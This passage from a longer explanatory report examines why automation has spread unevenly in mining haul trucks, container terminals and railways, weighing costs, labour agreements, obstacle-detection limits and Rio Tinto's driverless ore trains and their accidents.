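Driverless equipment is still a small part of mining. Cooper cites a GlobalData estimate that autonomous and autonomous-ready machines make up just over 4% of the main types of mining machinery. In Australia, the share among haul trucks is well over 10%, according to Mining Technology.

### Why smaller and changing mines use them less

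A mine needs a radio network, a control room, a detailed map and trained staff whether it has seven driverless trucks or seventy. If these cost $14 million, that is $200,000 per truck in a fleet of seventy but $2 million per truck in a fleet of seven. A mine that will close in five years also has little time to recover the money, while a large iron-ore mine may operate for decades.

According to Rollins, driverless trucks work best on long, repetitive routes between fixed points and are harder to use on narrow roads, in mixed traffic or in a pit that changes quickly. Each change to the pit requires more surveying and creates another chance for the map to be wrong, as it was for the water-cart driver at Jimblebar. The Western Australian code notes that the benefits are clearest in bulk mining and that complex orebodies may be difficult. In such orebodies, crews may have to follow thin or irregular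 seams and keep moving their equipment.

The minimum fleet size is falling, however. Caterpillar said in 2022 that early adopters had more than 70 trucks each, but that automation was becoming viable for fleets of fewer than 15. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* describes a later project to automate four trucks that work ten hours a day at a quarry in Virginia. Caterpillar sells these systems, and a pilot at one quarry doesn't show that other quarries would save money. A truck that works ten hours a day also replaces fewer drivers than one that runs around the clock.

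Converting existing trucks is another way to cut the cost. EACON has fitted its system to six Komatsu trucks at a gold mine in Western Australia. The trucks worked only by day at first, and later also at night. The mine avoids buying a new fleet, but engineers have to adapt the system to the brakes and controls of each model.

### Who works in the control room?

Controllers supervise the trucks without driving them. They assign trucks to excavators, open and close roads, let vehicles into the driverless area and deal with trucks that have stopped. If a truck stops for a rock, a controller may check the sensor data and send someone to move the rock. In Western Australia some controllers work at the mine and others in Perth, where they can't easily tell from a map whether a road is slippery. The state's regulator requires controllers to be competent and stresses that someone must verify local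 conditions, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*.

CiDi claims that one person can supervise about 100 trucks at a large mine. If each truck needed help once in a 12-hour shift, that person would have about seven minutes for each problem. A radio failure could also stop dozens of trucks at once. The ratio therefore depends on how rarely the trucks need help, and it does not count the mechanics, network engineers and field crews who keep them running.

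Rollins reported that the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona converted a fleet of 33 trucks to driverless operation and said it had kept more than 200 truck drivers by retraining them or moving them to other jobs. That is about six drivers per truck. Not every mine will have other jobs for so many people, and those jobs may require different qualifications or a move to a distant city.

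## Why are some container terminals automated and others not?

Only about one in eleven of the world's main container terminals has automated cranes or yard vehicles, even though a terminal looks easier to automate than a mine. The ground is flat and paved, the containers come in a few standard sizes, and the operator controls who enters. Even the automated terminals still need people to get a container from the ship to the gate.

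### From the ship to the gate

Unloading begins with the quay crane, which reaches over the ship, picks up a container and lowers it to the quay. At most terminals the operator sits in a cab high on the crane. At some newer terminals the operator works in an office, using video screens and a joystick, and software controls part of the crane's movement.

Dockworkers do the next job, unfastening the containers, by hand almost everywhere. Metal fittings called twistlocks hold the containers on a ship's deck together at the corners, and steel rods brace the stacks. Workers have to undo the rods before unloading (fitting them is called lashing). They also remove the twistlocks from each container, usually as it comes down to the quay. *On the lash* (Davison, 2026) quotes the insurer TT Club, which notes that workers still handle twistlocks manually "even in the most modern container terminals".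 They do this under hanging loads and among moving vehicles, and some have died.

A vehicle then takes the container to the storage yard. The vehicle may be a truck with a driver or an automated guided vehicle, a flat driverless carrier that cranes load and unload. Some terminals use straddle carriers instead, which stand over a container and lift it themselves. In the yard, a stacking crane on rails puts the container in a slot that software has chosen.

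When a road truck arrives to collect the container, the crane lifts it out of the stack and lowers it onto the trailer. Remote operators often control the lowering, because each driver parks slightly differently and may be standing nearby. At the gate, cameras read the container's number and the truck's details, and at some terminals a clerk checks them on a screen, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Port Infrastructure* (2024).

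*Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, from the textbook website Port Economics, Management and Policy, sorts automated terminals into three types. The table shows how they typically differ from a conventional terminal.

| Step | Conventional | Semi-automated | Fully automated | Completely automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quay crane | Operator in cab | Operator in cab | Operator in cab | Remote operator or automatic |
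| Lashing and twistlocks | By hand | By hand | By hand | By hand |
| Yard vehicle | Driver | Driver | Automatic | Automatic |
| Stacking crane | Operator in cab | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Loading a road truck | Operator in cab | Automatic, often with a remote operator at the end | As for semi-automated | As for semi-automated |

The labels overstate how automated terminals are. A "fully automated" terminal still has people in the cabs of its quay cranes, and a "completely automated" one still has people handling twistlocks.

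### Why automation starts in the yard

A terminal can fence people out of its container yard, but it can't keep them off the ship. In the yard, stacking cranes run on fixed rails above a block of containers, and the software records where it put each one. At one terminal in GAO's report, a fence separates this area from the places where people work, so the cranes don't need to recognise pedestrians, much like a metro train behind platform doors.

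A ship is much less predictable than the container yard. It rises with the tide, tilts as cargo comes off, differs in layout from the last ship, and has lashers and crew on board. *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), a UCLA Labor Center study that California's legislature required, says that automated equipment usually needs a tightly controlled environment, which unloading a very large ship hardly provides. Mistakes are also more disruptive at the quay. If one stacking crane stops, the others can keep working, but a stopped quay crane may delay the whole ship.

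Some terminals use quay cranes with two trolleys to keep lashers off the driverless vehicles' route. An operator uses the first trolley to bring a container from the ship to a platform on the crane, where workers remove the twistlocks by hand. The second trolley then automatically lowers the container to a driverless vehicle.

Automation has spread from stacking containers to other terminal work. Early automated terminals had automatic stacking, and later ones added automatic transport across the yard, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). Its example, a terminal in Xiamen that opened in 2016, combines both in one system. Hamburg's Altenwerder terminal is introducing remote-controlled cranes for loading trains, according to Port Strategy's *HHLA advances remote rail crane operations* (2026).

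### American ports and ports abroad

GAO compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones as of June 2023. All twenty had automated gates, but only four of the American ports had automated equipment for moving containers, compared with nine of the foreign ports. The table counts a port under each type of automation that at least one of its terminals used. GAO's category for stacking cranes includes remotely operated ones.

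| Equipment | US ports (of 10) | Foreign ports (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated stacking cranes | 4 | 9 |
| Automated guided vehicles | 1 | 7 |
| Remotely operated quay cranes | 0 | 6 |
| Automated straddle carriers | 1 | 0 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap because GAO chose the foreign ports from the 21 busiest in the world. Busier ports are likely to have more terminals, and a port counts as automated if even one of its terminals is. GAO's explanations for the gap come from interviews, and only four of the foreign ports took part.

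People in the industry gave GAO three main reasons. The first is that the foreign ports handle more cargo, which spreads the cost of the equipment over more containers. One interviewee thought a terminal needed at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units) a year to earn back the investment. A forty-foot container counts as two TEU. In 2021, a record year, the 12 terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach handled 20 million TEU, an average of only about 1.7 million each. The threshold isn't firm, though, because the UCLA study found automated terminals at ports handling as little as 250,000 TEU.

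Labour is another reason some terminals are automated and others are not. Some American labour agreements reserve certain tasks for union members or set a minimum number of workers. Some European ports automated because they were short of labour.

The last reason was that foreign ports move more containers from one ship to another, which spares them the work of loading trucks and trains. The Port of Singapore told GAO this was a key consideration in its decision to automate. But some researchers cited by UCLA argue that ship-to-ship traffic makes automation less suitable, because this traffic can easily move to a rival port and automation works best with steady volumes. This reason is therefore weaker than the other two.

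### How many terminals are automated now?

Port Economics, Management and Policy counted 76 automated container terminals in 2025, out of about 850 of relevant size. Automated terminals tend to be large, so they make up almost 15% of the total area. About 50 are semi-automated. Rodrigue's *Automated Container Terminals, Total Hectares, 2025* lists 16 as fully automated and 10 as completely automated. The completely automated group has grown fastest since 2021, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface*.

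China's official figures are hard to reconcile with this count. Xinhua (2025) reported in October that the country had built 60 automated container terminals, which would leave only 16 for the rest of the world. The 60 probably include terminals for dry bulk cargo such as coal and ore, because in January People's Daily's *China ranks first globally in number of intelligent ports* (2025) gave a combined total of 52 container and bulk terminals. An earlier ministry count, in India Seatrade News' *China asserts leadership in global automation in port technology*, was 21 container terminals and 28 bulk terminals.

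### Two studies of Los Angeles and Long Beach

In 2022, two studies reached opposite conclusions about the same two terminals, Long Beach Container Terminal and TraPac in Los Angeles. Each study had a sponsor with a stake in its findings, and both were published around the time of contract talks between West Coast employers and the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), according to Transport Topics' *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*.

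In *Terminal Automation in Southern California*, a study sponsored by the employers' association, Nacht and Henry compared paid hours in 2015, before two terminals switched to automated operation, with those in 2021. Hours rose by 31.5% at the automated terminals and by 13.9% at nearby conventional ones. The automated terminals also handled 44% more containers per acre during the pandemic. Nacht and Henry concluded that automation had added work.

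The union paid for *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022). According to UCLA's summary, the study measured the hours of dockwork each container required and how work on land had changed relative to work on ships. It estimated that automation had eliminated 572 to 627 jobs a year, equal to nearly 5% of the harbour's roughly 13,000 dockworkers. It also found that the two automated terminals' share of the harbour's containers had doubled, mostly because cargo moved there from conventional terminals.

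Both results can be true. Nacht and Henry report that the number of containers at the two automated terminals more than doubled. If hours rose by only 31.5%, each container took at least a third less paid work than before. At the conventional terminals, hours and cargo seem to have grown at similar rates, judging by the harbour's total growth and the two automated terminals' share of it. Automation therefore probably reduced the work per container, while cargo growth at the automated terminals hid the effect.

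The employers' comparison is seriously flawed because working hours move with a ship when it switches terminals within the harbour, so a rise at the automated terminals may be matched by a fall at neighbouring ones. The pandemic also sent so much cargo to the harbour that any terminal with spare capacity would have filled up. Both automated terminals had been rebuilt, and newer quays and better layouts may explain some of their higher output. The figures for paid hours leave out mechanics, whose work may well have increased.

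The union's estimate treats the work saved on each container as lost jobs, which is reasonable only if the same cargo would have come without automation. If the harbour had run out of space, some of that cargo would have gone to other ports. Michigan Public (2022) reported that no union dockworker was laid off in 2020 or 2021, and that the contract guaranteed their base wages even when there was no work. So the loss would fall mainly on people hoping to join the union, who start as casual workers and may wait years for a permanent place.

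A third study, by the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation, simulated ten years of further automation. According to UCLA, it projected between 3,480 and 6,450 fewer jobs than without automation, even though it assumed a 10% gain in productivity. The range mostly reflects different assumptions about how many of the at-risk jobs would be lost.

### Do automated terminals perform better?

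Long Beach Container Terminal is the best American example of successful automation. Journal of Commerce (2026) reported in May that it is widely regarded as the most efficient terminal in the harbour. It was also expensive. According to UCLA, the port spent $1.4 billion on infrastructure there, and the terminal company also paid for much of the equipment.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. An American terminal tried remotely operated yard cranes but went back to conventional ones because the work was slower and the crane operators liked it less. UCLA cites productivity losses of 7 to 15% at automated ports abroad. The Port of Auckland abandoned its automation programme after productivity fell substantially.

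Automated cranes can do worse than people when something unexpected happens. Rain or fog can block a camera's view when an operator in the cab could still see, and a misplaced container may have to wait for a person to sort it out. The 2023 West Coast contract created the job of automation clerk to handle such cases. Conventional terminals have the same problems, but their crane operators and drivers can solve many of them on the spot.

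The clearest gain is space. Automated stacking cranes can place containers closer together, which matters to a terminal with no room to expand. One American operator told GAO that rebuilding its terminal had doubled capacity, although equipment broke down more often than before. Another reported that injuries had fallen from two or three a month to none since it introduced automated stacking cranes, but it had used them for only a few months. Fencing people out of the yard should make it safer, though this doesn't help the lashers.

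Labour savings vary just as much. At the Patrick terminal in Sydney, the workforce fell from 436 to 213 within two years of the arrival of automated straddle carriers, according to UCLA. At the rebuilt American terminal, total labour costs rose, partly because the terminal was handling more cargo. American ports and terminal operators estimated that recovering the cost of automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the equipment may need replacing. GAO found too little research on the effects of port automation to draw broad conclusions, so a company considering automation has to rely heavily on its own forecasts.

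### What the East and Gulf Coast contract allows

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas work under a contract that runs until 30 September 2030. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), negotiated it with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents the employers. The union went on strike for three days in 2024 during the talks, and automation was the most contentious issue, according to Fortune (2025). Top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, according to the ILA (2025).

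USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* bans "fully-automated" terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". The ban on terminals has little effect, because no large terminal is entirely without people. The ban on equipment matters more, because it appears to rule out driverless yard vehicles. A separate clause bans remotely operated quay cranes, even though a person controls them. GAO had found such cranes at six of the ten foreign ports it reviewed.

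Employers may install new remotely operated stacking cranes. An ILA member must control the container's vertical and horizontal movement when the crane is serving a ship or a truck, but software may help. An appendix suggests cameras, sensors and equipment that stops the load from swinging, so that an operator can work with two-inch gaps between containers. Employers may keep the current staffing for stacking cranes already in use.

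The contract requires at least one operator for each new crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Local negotiations set staffing for when it is serving only ships, subject to approval by the union's national leadership and USMX. At many automated terminals abroad, one remote operator looks after several cranes, because each needs help for only a small part of its work. American employers can still use the new cranes to stack containers more densely, but they save much less on labour.

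An employer must also give written notice before buying new technology that affects jobs. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on how to introduce it. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers of union and employer representatives has 30 days to resolve the dispute. An unresolved case must go to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the hearings to decide. The process could take seven months, plus the hearings. Since the arbitrator's decision is binding, the union can delay permitted technology but can't veto it.

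The contract also lets the union request an audit by an outside firm to check that the equipment does what the employer promised. A terminal that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day, and the union may withhold labour if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation. A stoppage would probably cost a large terminal far more than the fine.

### Labour agreements or doubtful returns?

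Doubtful returns are probably a bigger reason why most terminals worldwide remain conventional. About nine-tenths have no automated cranes or yard vehicles, and most of those are outside the United States. A small terminal may not have enough cargo to justify the investment, and one with spare land can add conventional equipment more cheaply.

Labour agreements and union opposition probably explain more of the gap in automation between large American ports and large ports abroad. American ports are less automated, even though dockworkers' high wages should make automation more attractive. Nacht and Henry put the average pay of a full-time ILWU member at about $195,000 a year.

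The West Coast offers a partial test, because its dockworkers' contract has allowed automated terminals since 2008. By early 2024, only three of the 12 terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach used automated equipment, and none did in Oakland, Seattle or Tacoma. This suggests that permission alone doesn't lead most terminals to automate. But employers still faced opposition after winning the right to automate. When APM Terminals wanted up to 130 automated straddle carriers at its Pier 400 terminal in Los Angeles, protests disrupted port commissioners' meetings in 2019. The company later agreed to train dockworkers to repair the machines, according to FreightWaves' *Port Report*.

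*Port Commission Hesitation Delays Terminal Automation at LA-Long Beach* (MGN, 2026) reports that the commissioners have remained reluctant to approve automation. By May 2026, the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach wanted the union's agreement before such projects went ahead, according to the Journal of Commerce. Poor returns therefore can't be the only reason automation has spread slowly on the West Coast.

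The two explanations also overlap, since a rule that requires one operator per crane reduces the return on the crane. A terminal that mainly needs space may still buy remote stacking cranes under the East Coast contract and pay for the operators, but one that mainly wants to cut labour costs has little reason to buy them before 2030.

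## Why do mainline trains keep a driver when one ore railway does not?

Mainline railways, like many metros, keep drivers mainly for tasks other than controlling the train's speed. Main lines run across open country, where it would be too expensive to protect the whole route with walls and platform doors as a metro does. Rio Tinto's ore railway in Western Australia has no such walls either, but its trains cross the desert without a crew.

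### What a mainline driver does besides driving

A mainline driver watches the track for people, vehicles, fallen trees and damaged rails, and sounds the horn to warn anyone nearby. The driver also feels how the train is running. The Japanese passenger railway JR East (2024) relies on drivers to notice when a bullet train shakes abnormally and to brake, but it is developing equipment that will make the emergency stop.

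When a train breaks down, the driver has to find out why. On a freight train the cause may be a burst brake hose more than a kilometre behind the cab. Someone has to walk back and either repair it or decide that the train can move on slowly. Until then the crew must keep the train from rolling away and, if the signalling may have failed, warn other trains.

Having a driver doesn't guarantee that this goes well. In 2018 a loaded 42,500-tonne BHP ore train ran away in the same region as Rio Tinto's railway. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the national accident investigator, found in *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022) that unclear communication to drivers about a safety-critical step had contributed. BHP eventually derailed the train on purpose, destroying 245 wagons and 2 km of track.

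### How far does a train travel before it stops?

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is *v*/2, so it covers a distance of *d* = *v*²/(2*a*). Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the stopping distance.

The table applies this formula to four vehicles. The decelerations are rounded assumptions for firm braking in dry conditions. A deceleration of 1 m/s² reduces speed by 3.6 km/h every second. The stopping distances leave out reaction time. The last column gives the highest speed from which each vehicle could stop for a person it detects 50 or 70 m ahead, allowing one second before the brakes act.

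| Vehicle | Speed | Assumed deceleration | Stopping distance | Highest speed for detection at 50 m / 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro train | 80 km/h | 1.1 m/s² | 220 m | 34 / 41 km/h |
| Passenger train | 160 km/h | 0.8 m/s² | 1,230 m | 29 / 35 km/h |
| Loaded freight train | 80 km/h | 0.15 m/s² | 1,650 m | 13 / 16 km/h |
| Highway truck | 105 km/h | 4.5 m/s² | 95 m | 62 / 76 km/h |

Trains need a long distance to stop because steel wheels grip steel rails far less well than rubber tyres grip asphalt. A loaded freight train needs even more, because its brakes are weak for its weight and usually take time to act along its whole length. If a freight driver sees a car stuck on a crossing 1 km ahead and brakes at once, the train will still hit it at about 50 km/h.

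At mainline speeds, a driver who sees an obstacle can often only sound the horn and reduce the force of the crash, so railways rely on signals to keep trains apart. In December 2019 a freight train passed a caution signal and then a stop signal north-east of Perth. Emergency braking began only when a stationary grain train came into view, and the driver died in the collision, according to ATSB's *Train collision highlights shared responsibility of train drivers and operators* (2024). Automatic train protection would probably have prevented the collision by braking much earlier. A driver's eyesight is more useful in yards and stations, where trains move slowly.

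### How well can a train detect people?

*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers et al., 2026) describes one of the most thorough recent trials on a working railway. The Dutch operator NS and the train maker CAF fitted a passenger train with cameras, lidar and software for GoA4. Between June and September 2025, the train made 49 automatic runs without passengers between Hengelo and Enschede, on a busy line that also carries intercity and freight trains. It covered about 392 km in under ten hours of driving. A safety driver and test staff were on board throughout.

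The software stops the train if it detects a person on the track or within half a metre of it. If the person is farther away but within 1.5 m of the track, the train slows down until it has passed them. The software also treats objects as slightly closer than the camera estimates, because those estimates can be off by nearly 10%.

In a private yard in Amersfoort, the train's stereo camera consistently detected a mannequin at up to 50 m. A second sensor box, which combined lidar with other cameras, reached 70 m. Lidar didn't extend the range further because too few of its laser pulses came back from distant objects to locate them. The tests took place in daylight with the train standing still, and the mannequin wore a reflective vest like a yard worker's. A child in dark clothes at dusk would be much harder to detect.

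The Dutch train can brake at 1.1 m/s², the same rate as the metro train in the table. With a range of 50 m, it can therefore travel at up to about 34 km/h, the same limit Braakman and colleagues calculate, and a range of 70 m raises this to 41 km/h. Even at 34 km/h, the train would stop just as it reached the person. The system is designed to stop 15 m short, which cuts the speed to about 28 km/h.

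Detecting a person 50 m away is enough in a Dutch yard, where the limit is 20 km/h, but not on the main line. At 80 km/h the train needs 247 m to stop, including reaction time, so it would still be doing about 75 km/h when it reached the person. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h on the open line. The 8 km trip, which took 9 to 13 minutes in the trial, would then take at least 16.

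The system didn't miss any obstacle in the moving tests, but this is weak evidence. The obstacle tests took place at 20 km/h in good weather, and most involved another train or the buffers at the end of a track. The team made at least ten runs with mannequins in the yard at Enschede. A system that misses one person in five would still have about a one in ten chance of completing ten runs without a miss. The system also made cautious mistakes, such as slowing down for people standing safely behind the line on a platform.

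The trial left out much of a driver's other work. Braakman and colleagues call the conditions "happy flow", meaning that nobody deliberately tested equipment failures or emergencies. Staff still had to test the brakes by hand after uncoupling the train. The safety driver took over several times, for example when the train had trouble locating itself or couldn't restart after a station stop. In the tests, a remote driver in Utrecht, 116 km away, successfully stopped the train and drove it on.

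Longer-range sensors would help on straight track but can't see round curves, so Braakman and colleagues suggest adding detectors beside the track, particularly at level crossings. Regulators also have to decide what standard to set. If a driverless train must be able to stop for any person on the line, hardly any mainline train could run at its present speed, with or without a driver. If it only has to do as well as a driver, it needs to see about as far as one, sound the horn and brake, and regulators have to accept that it will sometimes hit something.

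### Automatic driving with a driver in the cab

Automatic driving at GoA2 is already available for main lines. A trackside computer sends the train its stopping points and times, the gradients and the speed limits, and software on board works out when to accelerate and brake. The European Train Control System (ETCS), Europe's signalling standard, provides the automatic train protection. London's Thameslink trains have run this way through the city centre since 2018.

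*The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues) reports that EU technical rules from 2023 fully specify GoA2 on top of ETCS. Trains and trackside equipment from different makers should therefore work together.

A metro can order its trains and signalling as one package, so interoperability matters much less to it than to a main line. A freight train from Rotterdam to Genoa runs through four countries, and a different organisation manages the track in each. For the train to run without a driver, those organisations would all need to agree on how it reports an obstacle, what it does next and who may tell it to continue. ETCS has no function for detecting obstacles, because its designers assumed there would be a driver. Gurnik and colleagues cite research that describes connecting equipment from many suppliers as a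 main barrier to GoA3 and GoA4 on main lines.

The Dutch trial ran into this problem within a single country. No Dutch yard has ETCS, so CAF had to build an adapter for the older national system. The Netherlands also had no trackside system for automatic operation, so NS developed its own. A common standard for GoA4 is still at an early stage, according to Braakman and colleagues, and a railway that buys a GoA4 system now may therefore have to replace parts of it later.

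### Czech and Japanese plans for going further

Czech engineers chose a quiet regional line, which runs about 20 km between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov, to test GoA3 and GoA4. The line is unfenced and has several level crossings without barriers or lights. Gurnik and colleagues planned the tests for early 2026, using a converted railcar called EDITA. More than 20 scenarios cover normal running and faults, and the obstacles include road vehicles and livestock. The tests should also show whether one supplier's digital map or sensors can replace another's without disrupting the rest of the system.

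The line has ETCS, and a project member manages the line, which makes it easier to get permission for experiments. An ordinary main line would have more traffic and more companies to consult. The paper describes a plan and gives no results.

JR East starts with much better conditions. Its bullet trains, the Shinkansen, run on separate tracks without level crossings, and the company controls both the trains and the track. It plans to introduce GoA2 on 60.8 km of the Jōetsu line, between Nagaoka and a depot in Niigata, by March 2029. In the following financial year, empty trains should begin running at GoA4 over the 5.1 km between Niigata station and the depot. Starting with empty trains avoids having to evacuate passengers. The Dutch trial also ran without passengers.

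Automatic driving with a driver should reach the rest of the route to Tokyo by the mid-2030s. JR East does not plan to take drivers out of passenger trains until then, and it still intends to keep crew on board (GoA3). It cites Japan's shrinking population as a reason for automating. The railway has few physical obstacles and a growing shortage of workers, but it still expects to take more than a decade to remove drivers, perhaps because its trains carry hundreds of people at very high speed.

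### How Rio Tinto runs trains without a crew

Rio Tinto controls the mines, track, trains and ports in its driverless rail system, AutoHaul, so it could choose one signalling supplier and change everything together. Jackson, who interviewed the company's Shaun Robertson for *Railway Gazette International* in 2019, describes AutoHaul as based on the European Train Control System (ETCS). Its train protection is therefore much the same as on a modern European main line.

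A driver still prepares each train, setting up the data link to the control centre in Perth, then climbing down and switching on automatic operation from outside the cab. Controllers then dispatch the train. Blue lights on the roof show that it is running automatically, and red or green lights beside the steps show ground staff whether they can safely board. Drivers also take trains through the ports and coastal yards and through the loading stations at two mines.

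On the main line, detectors do some of what a driver would do. Trackside sensors stop a train if something is dragging beneath it. If an axle bearing overheats, the train may go no faster than 40 km/h until its next planned stop. *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, by Yusuf, MacDonald and fellow engineers at Hitachi, AutoHaul's main supplier, describes a team in Perth that handles locomotive alarms and requests repairs.

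When a train stops and staff in Perth can't restart it, a rapid-response team drives out to it. These teams include former train drivers, who can make minor repairs, reset the system or drive the train manually. Company officials said at a webinar that more than 98% of trips reach their destination, according to Sneider's *Rio Tinto finds success in its autonomous freight-train operation*. That figure includes trips interrupted by an incident, so it doesn't show how often a train needs help.

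The network has 42 public level crossings. Each has a laser system that checks for objects between the barriers, and cameras that let controllers see what is there. If something is blocking the crossing, the signalling shortens the distance an approaching train may travel, so that it stops before the crossing. This works only if the train is far enough away, which means at least 75 seconds for a loaded train at 80 km/h with the braking assumed in the table. Rio Tinto's trains probably need less time because their electronically controlled brakes act on all the wagons almost simultaneously, but they still can't stop for someone who drives onto the crossing at the last moment.

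AutoHaul began without sensors to recognise obstacles ahead between crossings. Each locomotive has a detector that registers a collision. The train then stops, and a controller checks the recorded video before deciding whether it can continue. In 2022 Rio Tinto still planned to add what Railway Technology calls a "forward-looking capability". By May 2023 the company was assessing the results of a study of two such systems, according to Hitachi Rail's *Australia* (2023). Both could potentially detect hazards 1.5 to 2 km away, which is about the stopping distance of a loaded freight train, so they might sometimes prevent a collision on straight track.

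With no driver to see them, track workers need other protection. They have long used electronic equipment to keep trains out of the section where they work, and Rio Tinto connected this equipment to AutoHaul, with satellite positioning as a backup. Some crews instead rely on a lookout to warn them of approaching trains. According to Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR), the company has been developing devices for these crews that sit on the track and make a passing train sound its horn and flash its lights.

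### Approval, cost and benefits

Rio Tinto first studied automation in 2006 and 2007, paused the project during the market downturn and began installing ETCS in 2014. During 2017 it ran trains automatically with drivers on board. That year it also completed a 100 km run with nobody on board, which the regulator's staff helped supervise, according to Mining Technology. The regulator gave its approval in May 2018, two months before the first driverless delivery. By February 2019, 51 of the 57 trains were running without drivers. The other six were too close to retirement to be worth converting.

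Lido Costa, the project's principal engineer, told Rail Skills Hub that winning that approval was one of the project's biggest challenges. Independent experts in four countries had to sign off on the system's safety. Rio Tinto also invited the regulator's staff on test runs during development, long before it asked them for a decision.

The US$940 million project cost about $18 million for each converted train. But the railway moves more than 320 million tonnes of ore a year, so the project cost about $3 for each tonne carried in a year. A railway with much less freight on the same length of track would find it far harder to recover the cost.

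Much of the benefit came from eliminating stops to change drivers. A round trip takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading, and a driver's shift lasts 12 hours, so each train had to stop about three times. Replacement drivers travelled by car across the desert, almost 1.5 million km a year in total, according to Rio Tinto. Robertson told Jackson that ending these journeys brought the biggest improvement in safety. A European freight train that reaches its destination within one shift would benefit much less.

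Trains also became more punctual. On one section that takes about 25 minutes, drivers' times varied by five minutes either way, but AutoHaul's vary by only 30 seconds. This helps controllers plan where trains pass each other on single track. The figures come from the company, which hasn't separated the effect of automating the driving from the effect of removing the driver. Automatic driving with a driver still aboard (GoA2) would probably have made running times just as consistent, but trains would still have stopped to change drivers.

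Rio Tinto kept most of its drivers, many of whom now also work as technicians. Officials at the webinar that Sneider reported on said the drivers found it hard to keep up their driving skills, a problem that driverless metros also have.

### Derailments and a collision

Driverless Rio Tinto trains have derailed several times. Twenty wagons came off the track near the Gudai-Darri mine in September 2022, according to Mining Monthly's *Australian Transport Safety Bureau*. About 30 wagons derailed near the port of Dampier in June 2023, and 38 empty wagons derailed in February 2024. Nobody was hurt in the 2023 and 2024 derailments, according to The Nightly's *Rio Tinto autonomous train derails in the Pilbara at Galah Station*.

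A driver might not have prevented these derailments. In 2015, before AutoHaul, a Rio Tinto train derailed where the track had probably buckled in extreme heat, according to ATSB's *Derailment of Rio Tinto train ND575, near Tom Price, Western Australia*. BHP and Fortescue have also had derailments on their ore railways in the region. Australian Mining Review reports that Rio Tinto said AutoHaul "worked as required" in February 2024, but that is the company's judgement, not an investigator's.

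The most serious accident happened just after midnight on 13 May 2024, when a driverless train ran into stationary ore wagons about 80 km from Karratha. The collision damaged three locomotives and 22 wagons. Rio Tinto said nobody was nearby, according to Mining Weekly (2024).

Workers gave a different account in the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024). They said a driverless train had pulled itself apart by applying too much power over the top of a hill, leaving 222 wagons on the line. Two workers were on board the stranded section and four were on the ground beside it, preparing to attach a relief locomotive. They heard a mayday call on the radio, and the two on board got off. About 13 minutes after the call, another driverless train hit the rear of the wagons. The workers were at the front, more than 2 km from the impact, which may be why Rio Tinto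 said nobody was nearby. But a coupling can break at any point, so they could have been anywhere along the train.

The union believes that controllers mistakenly sent a command called an "on-site override" to a loaded train with no driver to notice the error, even though a supervisor had to approve every override. The command lets a recovery locomotive approach a train that has broken down. The locomotive's driver is supposed to stop short of the train, and the brakes come on if the driver doesn't respond to the command within 30 seconds. The union also says that Rio Tinto introduced the override after an earlier collision, at Marandoo.

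If this account is right, the company relied on two people to catch an error that software could have prevented by rejecting the command for any train with nobody on board. Rio Tinto suspended the override after the accident but said it was confident that AutoHaul, its signalling and its procedures were safe, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024).

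Investigators have not publicly settled the cause. The regulator first said a recovery train had reportedly hit the train it was sent to collect, which doesn't match the union's account. The ATSB decided not to follow up the accident, and the regulator's inquiry was still open in July 2024, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. When the trade magazine Mining & Quarry World wrote that none of the derailments had been linked to automation, it was too soon after the collision to rule out a link.

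Trains with drivers collide too. ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) describes how a BHP ore train driver who had been sleeping badly ran into the back of another train at low speed in March 2024. ONRSR's *Rail Safety Report* counts five collisions involving trains on Australian running lines in the year to June 2024, presumably including Rio Tinto's. With so few accidents, comparing rates for trains with and without drivers would mean little. Driverless trains do have one clear advantage, since they have no driver on board who could be killed in a collision.

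### Problems removed and risks accepted

The ore railway has a single owner, so it did not have to agree on equipment and rules with other railways. It carries only ore, so there are no passengers to look after when a train stops or evacuate if it catches fire. Sharing tracks with staffed trains was less difficult, since the signalling can keep any two trains apart if both have the right equipment.

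Rio Tinto removed its drivers without solving the problem of seeing and stopping for people on the open line. It accepted that a train might hit someone between crossings, that the control room might learn of it only afterwards, and that a broken-down train may have to wait for a team to arrive by road. These risks are easier to accept in a desert, where few people walk along the track and a delay mostly holds up the company's own ore. On a busy passenger line, one stranded train can delay thousands of people and several other operators.

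BHP's ore railway is also a private line through the same empty region, but it still used drivers in 2024, so those conditions aren't a sufficient reason to remove drivers. Rio Tinto also had enough traffic to repay the investment, its network was running at full capacity, and its long trips each needed several drivers.

Running trains without a driver would be much harder on railways where level crossings are closer together. Rio Tinto has 42 public crossings on 1,700 km of track, or about one every 40 km. The Dutch test route has three in 8 km. At that density, Rio Tinto would have had to fit lasers and cameras at more than 600 crossings.

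## What evidence supports the two-person crew rule on American trains?

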